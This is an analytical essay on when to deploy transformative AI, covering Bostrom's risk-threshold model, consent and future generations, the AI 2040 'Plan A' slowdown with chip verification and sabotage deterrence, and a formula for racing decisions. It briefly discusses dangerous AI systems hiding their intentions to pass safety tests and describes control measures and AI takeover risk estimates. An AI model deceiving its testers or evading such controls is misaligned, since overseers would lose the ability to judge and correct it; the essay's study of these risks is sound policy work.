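Discounting changes these waits only moderately, but it greatly affects the choice between deploying now and never deploying. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on giving full weight to centuries that people alive today may find hard to care about.

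Better lives after the launch are a reason to launch sooner, but a limited one. With the same discount rate and 10% safety progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately at a risk above 34%, because waiting would raise people's chance of reaching that future faster than death and discounting would reduce its value.

Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and the last change accounts for this. Bostrom gives *x* discounted years of life a value proportional to *x* to the power 0.74, which is in line with health economics studies. Doubling those years then makes them only 1.67 times as valuable, which is too little to justify the coin flip. The change favors more caution but does not overturn the basic result.

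### Developing fast and pausing late

The rate of safety progress will probably vary over time. Bostrom divides development into a first phase, before anyone has AGI, and a second phase, in which a developer has it but has not yet deployed it at scale. Researchers can study the dangerous system itself only in the second phase, so he expects that phase to begin with a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, followed by fast progress for about another year and then diminishing returns.

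In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year during the burst, then 25%, then 5% or 10%, and finally 2%. Under the threshold formula, waiting is worthwhile at 70% a year as long as the risk is above 2%. The threshold rises to 8% at a rate of 25% and to 32% at a rate of 5%, which is why the best pause is often short. A system that begins the pause with a 20% risk is therefore worth holding back during the first two periods, but not for long afterwards. In many of the scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

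If the decision-maker can also speed up the first phase, doing so is often best, because researchers reach the productive period sooner and fewer people die before the launch. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that any new dangers from near-AGI systems would be a reason to keep the pause short. A breakthrough against ageing would be a reason to wait longer. If age-related decline slowed by 90%, people could wait 50 years at a lower risk of death than they now face in ten.

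The best launch date also depends on what developers learn during the pause. In another version of the model, a developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Instead of a fixed date, the developer then needs a rule under which it launches early if the system keeps passing and holds back if the system keeps failing.

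Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but not moderately dangerous ones. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 10% risk or an 80% risk. If it passes one test, the chance that its risk is 10% rises from 50% to 82%, and if it passes a second, that chance rises to 95%. If the two possible risks are instead 10% and 20%, passing one test raises that chance only to 53%.

The model also assumes that systems do not deceive their testers. Häggström points out that this is a large part of what a test should establish. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at hiding their intentions, a long series of passed tests could lead the developer to launch early when it most needed to wait.

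### Whether the model supports racing

Bostrom's advice differs from a policy of racing because it requires a developer to move quickly towards AGI and then stop at the point when stopping could lose it first place. In his model, a single decision-maker sets the launch date, but a real developer can pause only until its rivals catch up, unless they agree to pause too.

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year before AGI, and a project would reach AGI on its normal schedule with a risk of 20%. If the project hurries and arrives two years early, the risk is 24.7%. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year at the start of a pause. At that rate, the project would have to pause for about nine weeks to get back to 20%. If it launches without pausing, more people live to see the launch but fewer survive it, and average life expectancy is slightly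 lower than if the project had not hurried.

Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead by pausing, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are short, and he notes that it is unclear who is ahead. At the 70% rate, a six-week pause would reduce a 20% risk to 17.4%, and a three-month pause would reduce it to 14.8%. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he thinks they might both suspend large training runs temporarily, perhaps with inspectors checking that the largest computing centres were idle.

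In the model, AGI's benefits and dangers are also the same whoever launches it, so there is no reason to care who gets there first. The model supports faster progress by everyone before AGI, as long as someone can then arrange a pause. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Growth is worth less risk than life

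Superintelligence might make people rich without making them live much longer. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In the simplest model of the earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, but each year of use carries the same risk of extinction.

The decision depends on how much people value a year of life compared with what they consume. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000 per person. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from growth, so people should use the AI. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, which is more than the gain, so they should stop at once.

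In the 1% case, people become richer and have more to lose, so eventually they should stop. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If welfare is logarithmic in consumption, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, they should continue for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times higher, and they would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones also considers a case in which welfare has an upper limit (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2). They should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total extinction risk of 4%.

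The declining value of extra wealth matters much less if AI also reduces mortality, because people are then trading lives for lives. Someone who would refuse a large risk for the sake of growth could accept the same risk to reduce mortality. Bostrom's high limits on acceptable risk therefore depend far more on medical progress than on economic growth.

Safety work doesn't reduce the danger over time in this simple model. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the paper and adds pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had affected the results on how long to pause. With the corrected code, the optimal pause is longer than zero in some cases.

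### Whose interests count

People have 40 years left to live on average, but this varies widely. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of it each year. According to Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are ill or poor also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that a policy that prioritises the worst off should therefore favour a shorter wait than one that treats everyone's gains equally.

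The view that people gain little from living much beyond 70 leads to the opposite conclusion. On that view, the old have already had most of what life can offer, so an early launch mainly endangers the young. Bostrom replies that old age is unattractive mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He notes that even now, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

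Adding up years of life also ignores how those years are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom allows that *x* could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch that most people would call mass murder could then pass his simplest test. If it were certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, the average would rise from 40 years to 56.

Häggström objects that the model also leaves out most of what people want. They may care about what happens after their death, or want humanity to continue, as he does. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked, would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. That attitude differs from the one in Bostrom's tables. He thinks it would be unacceptably paternalistic to overrule such people on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests.

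Bostrom discusses concern for other people. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and he expects such wishes to roughly cancel out. This argument covers only concern for people already alive. He accepts that some of them also care about future generations, but leaves that concern out of the calculation.

Häggström finds this omission astonishing, because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should carry great weight in decisions today. He also complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless policy that cites the paper by saying he only calculated what one moral view implies. Bostrom gave much the same defence to other critics in an online discussion of the paper. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct, but thought it might be one part of a more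 plausible view, like one party in a parliament. He also pointed out that governments usually care even less about distant generations, and not very much about foreigners.

This is a fair defence of the tables, which show what follows from stated assumptions. It is a weaker defence of the surgery comparison, which Bostrom calls "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it holds only on one moral view. Unlike failed surgery, which leaves the patient's healthy children alive, a failed deployment of transformative AI could kill everyone.

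### Consent

Surgeons also ask for a patient's consent before they operate. In Häggström's taxi example, the driver proposes to jump a drawbridge as it opens to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car, and the passenger naturally refuses.

Häggström compares the taxi driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He grants that a new AI model offers a much greater benefit than saving five minutes. But it could endanger eight billion people instead of four, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. Unlike the driver, Altman also doesn't ask permission.

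Bostrom's surgery comparison is a good reply to part of this. Refusing to jump the bridge does almost no harm, while refusing superintelligence might lead to people's deaths. But the comparison does not answer the point about permission, since operating on an unwilling patient would be wrong even if the odds were excellent.

The medical standard of informed consent is difficult to apply to a whole planet. Giving every person a veto would stop almost every large project, but without vetoes some people would bear a risk they had refused, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population" and says Bostrom's silence about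 consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

Requiring consent can also count against waiting, since a dying woman who would gladly take the risk has not agreed to a delay that will outlast her. Still, voters can reverse a decision to wait at the next election, while extinction would be permanent. The more serious problem with relying on consent is that a majority can approve a bad gamble. People now alive might vote for a launch that was good for them but bad for later generations, who would have no say. Consent is therefore a separate requirement, which a plan could fail even if its net effect were good.

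### Counting future generations

Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* considered the same choice from the impersonal perspective. He now summarises it as arguing that even very long delays in technological development can be best if they reduce extinction risk. Suppose humanity could have a million good years ahead of it. A one-year delay would lose a millionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction from 20% to 19% would justify a delay of more than 12,000 years.

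The people who die during the delay still matter on this view, but they are a tiny part of everyone who will ever live. The chance that something else destroys humanity first limits how long it makes sense to wait. In this case, according to Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom also summarises, people should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard, meaning the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

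Suppose the hazard of waiting is 0.1% a year, the figure Carlsmith uses, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk of a bad launch each year. When that risk is 20%, a year's work raises the chance that a launch goes well from 80% to 82%. This is a proportional gain of 2.5%, far more than the hazard, so waiting is right. When the risk is 1%, a year's work raises the chance from 99% to 99.1%, which only just matches the hazard, so it is time to launch.

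At a constant rate of progress, the threshold is *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *h* is the background hazard. This rule can be compared with Bostrom's person-affecting model. The middle row below gives the survival of later generations as much total weight as the extended lives of everyone now alive:

| What counts | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life of people now alive | 8 months | 9.4 years |
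| Both, with equal weight | 6.6 years | 16 years |
| Only whether humanity survives | 29 years | 38 years |

The middle row is relevant to Bostrom's reply that the person-affecting view could be one party in a moral parliament. Adding a second party with equal weight that cares about later generations makes the best wait at a 20% risk about ten times as long.

Whether premise 5 is true thus depends heavily on who counts. If only the lives of present people matter and the risk is 20%, another year of waiting is justified only if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. If only humanity's survival matters, a reduction of just 0.08 points is enough. A delay that lowers the risk by half a point a year would therefore be a mistake on the first view but easily justified on the second. Even in the last stage of Bostrom's pause, when safety work removes only 2% of the risk each year, the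 second view implies that people should wait until the risk is below about 5%. On the first view, they should launch at any risk below 54%.

Counting future people can also make tiny risks seem intolerable. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If he includes the 10¹⁶ future people that Bostrom once estimated for this planet alone, the figure rises to 10 billion. He doesn't trust expected values when the probability is so small and the harm so large. He also considers future generations an impractical detour in arguments about AI, which might kill everyone by 2030.

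Häggström can do without them because he thinks the present risk is well into double digits. He mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not name a limit of his own, but says it is far below the present risk. Someone with such a limit could reject an immediate launch even if they counted only people now alive, though launching would sometimes be right under Bostrom's formula.

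The waits of 29 and 38 years also assume that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and that the background hazard stays at 0.1% a year. If a long delay made war more likely or left AI development to less careful states, the hazard would be higher and the best wait would be shorter. At a hazard of 1% a year, people concerned only with humanity's survival should launch once the risk had fallen to about 9%, after eight years instead of 29.

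## Slower plans and how they can fail

Waiting several years is possible only if someone can make every serious developer wait. Premise 6 of the case against reckless plans is that a better alternative is feasible. Slow plans have to meet the same standard as fast ones, because they can also end in catastrophe.

### Plan A

The most detailed slow plan comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting nonprofit released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this course Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes the main steps:

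- 2029: The United States proposes an agreement and China accepts. Owners and suppliers of large data centres declare their purchases and sales, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training runs stop. People can still use existing models.
- 2030: Research restarts under common rules, and companies then raise AI capabilities gradually.
- 2035: AI matches the top human experts in every field, and companies stop making it more capable.
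- 2040: Regulators loosen the limits, and development towards superintelligence resumes.

One unusual shared rule requires companies to publish almost all their research, so that rivals and outside auditors can see how each company trains its frontier models and raise the alarm. Another requires regulators to steer progress towards larger computers and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm that has leaked.

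Before developers go further, they have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that these arguments rest mainly on control. Network connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out of the data centre would take decades. Guards search staff for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the system does. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence. The plan is to solve alignment during the pause at expert level, with the AIs doing most of the research.

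The last step is much bolder than the earlier ones. By 2040 people have handed so many institutions over to AIs that they could no longer shut all the AIs down, so any mistake would be permanent. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes that the scenario's authors seem careful not to call the handover wise. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi reports that Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario, wants a slower handover, and that the scenario's authors would prefer one too.

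### The authors' odds

The project compares Plan A with several alternatives. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, estimated how each would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports his figures, which measure takeoff from the first AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. The table shows the risk of a takeover, calculated from Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding one.

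| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk that misaligned AI takes over | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulation in the United States only | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

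These numbers are judgements, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact values, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His co-authors disagree widely about some of them. Their risk estimates for Plan D, for example, range from 45% (Ryan Greenblatt) to 90% (Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director). Gan's 40% figure for a strict regulatory regime, which comes from the project, is not an estimate for Plan A.

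By Lifland's figures, Plan A still leaves more than a one in four chance of a takeover, even though he expects it to allow a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D. If 5,000 times as much work removes less than two thirds of the risk, much of the remaining danger presumably comes from problems that more work would not solve, such as a deal that breaks down or a mistake that all the researchers share.

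The estimates also apply only once a government has begun the plan. Suppose a campaign for Plan A succeeds with probability *q*, a campaign for American regulation (Plan C+) succeeds with probability *r*, and the world races if the chosen campaign fails. The risk is 75 − 47*q* per cent with the Plan A campaign and 75 − 20*r* per cent with the regulation campaign, so campaigning for Plan A is the better choice if *q* is more than about 0.43*r*. For example, if the regulation campaign has a 50% chance of success, the Plan A campaign needs only about a 21% chance to be as good a choice. The two campaigns could also help each other, since a country that already regulates its own companies has more to offer in a negotiation.

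### Whether governments would agree

In the scenario, China accepts because it fears the same disruption as the United States and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. But the terms are unequal. According to Hamamoto, the United States gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. thezvi reports that one critic thinks China might accept equality but never a deal that made American superiority permanent, and that another expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no agreement would satisfy both governments. thezvi replies that many peace treaties looked impossible until shortly before they were signed. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't make any particular treaty likely.

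The existing talks are far more modest. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in May 2026, the two countries planned a dialogue on AI risk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want it to remain an exchange of technical practices, with no negotiation over export controls. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, likewise recommends a limited programme he calls "AI safety in parallel". A practical obstacle, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), is that neither government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate models and authority over national security. The think tank IFP is more ambitious and wants the American side to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

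The 2029 deal might also come too late. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If that happened, the deal would come after the point when progress might speed up most.

Partly for such reasons, the project suggested in August that the United States could begin with domestic rules and extend them to other countries later. One option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work they disclose, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The project argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have fewer advanced American models to learn from.

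Other critics doubt that slowing down would help make AI safer. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned during a pause in 2023 about making a 2026 model such as Anthropic's Mythos safe. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, replied that Plan A calls for developing AI quickly to the level of top experts and pausing only then. That is a good reply, because researchers would spend the pause working with systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

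James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute seriously doubts the scenario's economics, in which American output grows by about 50% in a single year. The argument for slowing AI does not depend on such growth, but in the scenario the growth funds a large dividend to every American adult. Without that dividend, the public would have less reason to accept a decade of restrictions.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, does not know whether superintelligence is close. He suggests that believers and sceptics agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, after which the sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that people would honour the agreement, because developers have already rushed ahead after events that people once regarded as warning signs.

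### Checking compliance without trust

An agreement between rivals has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. Governments can't easily inspect software, so most proposals begin with the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names two methods: controlling where the hardware goes and modifying the chips to help with monitoring. The supply chain makes the first method easier because only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company builds the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

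*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme needs special-purpose verification devices in the data centres and a shared facility, checked by both sides, that can run computations without revealing private data. A country could then show a rival that it was following the rules without handing over its models. Nobody has yet built such a system at the scale an agreement would need.

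In Plan A, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power has to account for its chips. Hamamoto gives this threshold as about 2,800 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, so the world total would be about 280 million. Each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of that total. Hiding 1% would still leave 2.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 28 training runs of 100,000 each.

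Alexander gives a slightly higher figure, 1.5%, and reports the project's calculation that a secret programme of this size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Legal computing power grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so a hidden stock that stayed the same size would be almost negligible by comparison. But a secret project could ignore the safety rules that hold back everyone else.

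Better algorithms would weaken the scheme. Carlsmith cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need fewer than 2,800 after about three and a half years, few enough to stay below the reporting threshold. If algorithms improved ten times more slowly, this would take about 34 years. How long chip monitoring works therefore depends on whether governments can also slow research.

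In a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, one reader wanted to restrict knowledge of advanced AI to researchers with a security clearance. Kokotajlo, replying for the AI Futures Project, said this could slow progress but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly. Publishing the algorithm has the opposite weakness of giving it to everyone.

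### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for stopping the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty for doing this, which would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. Governments would introduce it in stages. They would locate computing power mainly by tracking chips through the supply chain, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and many small ones could train a model together. The proposal concedes that advances in algorithms could weaken the treaty and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

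The project calls its own version of a halt Plan S. Existing models keep running, but governments forbid large training runs and research into better algorithms, and progress slows at least tenfold. The project says Plan S might be better than Plan A, but recommends Plan A because it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade. The race would then restart with less safety research than under Plan A, since researchers would have had only older systems to study.

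Soares replies that people who work with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers, much as Bowkis and colleagues feared. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a halt.

The choice between Plan A and a halt depends partly on how long such agreements last. If a treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 57% chance of surviving the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 28% chance of surviving 25 years. Some supporters of a halt want more than 25 years, so that people can enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. Kokotajlo thinks it almost impossible to greatly raise the whole population's intelligence in less than about 30 years. A halt with that purpose would need to be far more durable than Plan A.

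### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals who can't agree might still restrain each other with threats. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, the others would sabotage its project, at first perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run and in the extreme case by bombing the data centre. This threat is meant to deter every state from trying. According to the Longterm Wiki, supporters say the threat already exists and could help bring about formal agreements.

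The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which an attacker could expect its own destruction. But a nuclear attack is easy to recognise, while a bid for dominance through AI may look like ordinary research. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal allows for.

Even fairly good spies would often give false warnings. Suppose that a rival prepares a bid for dominance in 5% of years, and that spies detect 80% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. They would then give a correct warning in 4% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about 70% of their warnings would be false. A state that attacked after every warning would have a 63% chance of attacking without cause at least once in ten years. It could wait for stronger evidence, but an intelligence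 explosion might be over before the evidence arrived.

States also have no agreed red line. One state may consider its research permissible while another sees it as an intolerable threat, and a state hit by a cyberattack may respond with missiles. Threats of attack also depend on having a target. If progress comes from better algorithms, or from many small sites working together, there may be no single data centre whose loss would stop it.

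Plan A includes a more orderly version, called mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to destroy machines instead of people. The United States and China put their new data centres in countries that the other side could easily reach, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Each side would lose the computing power it needed to race.

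The arrangement reduces the need to find hidden targets, but someone still has to decide when the other side has broken the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario has no procedure for settling disputes before the destruction begins, and asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" A court of inspectors and a series of smaller, escalating penalties might help. But by 2034 much of the world's economy would depend on these machines, so leaders might hesitate to carry out the threat even after a serious violation. One reader also doubted that Canadian voters would welcome thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because Canada is easy to attack.

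### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom's warning that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good applies to agreements of every kind. The simplest failure is that careful developers stop and careless ones overtake them. *Radical Optionality* warns that a strict national law can have a similar effect by driving work to countries with less oversight. Controls on the supply of chips are the best answer, because a developer that moves abroad still needs hardware. The United States already has some experience restricting chip sales, but the AI Futures Project expects about 1% of sales to go untracked, mostly because of smuggling and discarded chips.

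A ban may also drive work into secrecy. Developers would hide results and models they would otherwise have released, so outsiders would lose the chance to notice a dangerous system early. Plan A combines inspections with open research, and offers cash and an amnesty to people who reveal undeclared chips. Those rewards could persuade smugglers, but probably not a government that had hidden the chips itself. The main evidence that a secret government project would fail is an estimate from Plan A's own model that it would take more than a decade.

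If developers see a ban coming, they have a reason to buy chips and finish their largest training runs first. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a year's notice would let companies enter the pause with four times as much. To prevent this, Plan A would stop new training runs in the first year, before the inspectors have good equipment. Another of the project's proposals would let companies automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so a model rushed through training just before a pause would be less useful. Neither measure has been tested. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, which would warn every developer months before any treaty existed.

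A ban on all training would rule out some safety research, such as experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained small models. An exemption for small runs would allow these experiments. Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that such work can be useful, but weaker evidence about the most capable systems. Plan A therefore lets capabilities rise during the slowdown, although this makes it more dangerous if the slowdown collapses.

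Enforcement can give a few people too much power. A government that controls every large computer can decide who may use AI, and it could use a real emergency to deny access to its opponents. The writer Ramez Naam thinks Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution and calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism". Plan A tries to limit this power by publishing research, spreading the technology among dozens of companies in many countries, and letting rival states inspect each other. Buterin sees this as an improvement, because a switch that stops everyone's computers gives its holder less power than one that stops only an enemy's. Still, foreign inspectors would be there to check for forbidden training and might not object if a government mistreated its own citizens, and the design has not yet been shown to protect those citizens.

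Finally, the pause may end suddenly. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If Plan A collapsed in 2034, the world would have about 200 times as much computing power as when the plan began, and developers could use it for one enormous jump in capability. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to remove the extra computing power, if leaders carry it out.

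A participant in the LessWrong discussion preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms keep improving, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years. If the restriction ended suddenly, there would be less hardware for a race, but the better algorithms would remain and no one could destroy them.

### When there is less time or political will

A plan that suits two cooperating governments is useless to a company with a three-month lead and no help from either. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) therefore ranks plans by the political will they require. His plan labels differ from those in *AI 2040*, where Plan B means sabotage.

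| Greenblatt's plan | Support available | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow takeoff |
| B | US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | Leading company is willing to use its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Almost no institutional support | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power |

The right work changes from row to row. With ten years, researchers can investigate alignment thoroughly and wait for the results. With a few months, the company has to make AI systems just trustworthy enough to take over the safety research, a handover that Greenblatt expects might be "janky". In the last case, the small team has to choose measures undemanding enough for its colleagues to accept.

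Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and at 75% under Plan E, where there is even less will than under Plan D. In 2026 *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, put the risk under its own Plan A at between 19% and 30%. The two versions of Plan A differ in their details, so the figures are not directly comparable, but his earlier 7% looks optimistic when even the lowest later estimate is more than twice as high.

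Lifland's figures suggest that a plan can be less ambitious than Plan A and still be better than a full-speed race. If the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety instead of racing at full speed, takeoff lengthens by only about five weeks, yet he thinks the risk falls from 75% to 60%. Most of that improvement presumably comes from how the company uses its computing power and staff, since such a short delay can hardly account for it. American regulation would reduce the risk by another five points. If these estimates are even roughly right, premise 6 does not depend on China's agreement, because a leading company could, on its own, do better than racing at full speed.

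## Conditions under which a risky plan is the better choice

A developer that slows down to work on safety may be overtaken by a rival that doesn't. This is the best reason for a risky plan, but it justifies the risk only if the rival is likely to deploy and the harm from its deployment would be large compared with what more safety work could gain. A short formula compares these quantities.

### The formula

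Score a catastrophe as 0 and a successful deployment by this developer as 1. The developer can deploy now, or it can hold back, do more safety work and deploy later if nobody else has gone first. Deploying now is better if

1 − a > b(1 − c)v + (1 − b)(1 − d)(1 − L)

where

- *a* is the risk of catastrophe from deploying now
- *b* is the chance that another developer deploys first if this one holds back
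- *c* is the risk of catastrophe from the other developer's deployment
- *v* is the value of the other developer's success, compared with 1 for this developer's own
- *d* is the risk of catastrophe if this developer deploys after waiting
- *L* is the share of the value lost through delay

Both *b* and *d* depend on how long the developer waits. Ten years of safety work might make *d* very low, but a company acting alone would almost certainly lose its lead in that time. A supporter of waiting therefore can't count the safety gains from a ten-year delay while assuming the small chance of losing the lead that comes with a one-month delay.

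Usually, waiting would make the developer's own deployment safer, and the rival's deployment would be worse than deploying now. The decision then depends on *b*, and deploying now is better if

b > [(1 − d)(1 − L) − (1 − a)] / [(1 − d)(1 − L) − (1 − c)v]

If a rival is certain to go first and its system is exactly as dangerous as the developer's, the formula implies that the developer should deploy whenever it values its own success more than the rival's, however high the risk. Tan's model gives the same result.

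### A worked example

For illustration, suppose *a* is 30%, *b* is 50%, *c* is 40%, *v* is 0.8, *d* is 10% and *L* is 2%.

deploying now = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

holding back = 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.68

Deploying now is slightly better, even though it has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and holding back has a 25% chance. This is because the developer values a rival's success a fifth less than its own. Anyone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would hold back.

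The margin is so small that a modest change in almost any of the numbers reverses the answer:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Holding back is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of deploying now (*a*) | 30% | above about 32% |
| Chance that a rival goes first (*b*) | 50% | below about 45% |
| Risk of the rival's deployment (*c*) | 40% | below about 35% |
| Value of the rival's success (*v*) | 0.8 | above about 0.86 |
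| Risk after waiting (*d*) | 10% | below about 6% |

The cost of delay can't reverse the answer by itself. Even if delay cost nothing, holding back would be worth only 0.69.

### When the plan makes a rival hurry

The example assumes that the developer can deploy immediately, but a real plan to be first may take years. If the plan makes rivals hurry, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, it is worth less than 1 − *a*, because a hurried rival may still deploy first.

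Suppose the plan leaves a 10% chance that the rival deploys first, and haste raises the risk of the rival's deployment from 40% to 50%. The plan is then worth

0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.67

which is less than the 0.68 from holding back. A 7% chance that the hurried rival wins would already be enough to reverse the answer. So would two extra percentage points of risk in the developer's own system, if the race led it to skip some checks.

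A race also makes it hard to estimate *b*, the chance that a rival goes first if this developer holds back. People can observe only how fast the rival moves while this developer is racing. If the rival would slow down too, and *b* is really 40%, holding back is worth 0.72.

A rival that depends on copying the leader may slow down when the leader does, even if it doesn't want to. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises rough working notes that accompany the *AI 2040* scenario. The notes describe a case in which China advances mainly by using leaked American models and algorithms. American companies could then slow down early and keep almost all of their lead, because there would be less for China to copy.

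### Six conditions

A risky plan is likely to be the better choice only if it meets these conditions:

1. A rival is likely to deploy first, and its deployment would be clearly worse.
2. The developer has a real safety advantage.
3. Outsiders have checked its estimate of the risk.
4. It will spend its lead on safety.
5. No agreement that would remove the need for the plan is feasible.
6. It can stop if the evidence turns out badly.

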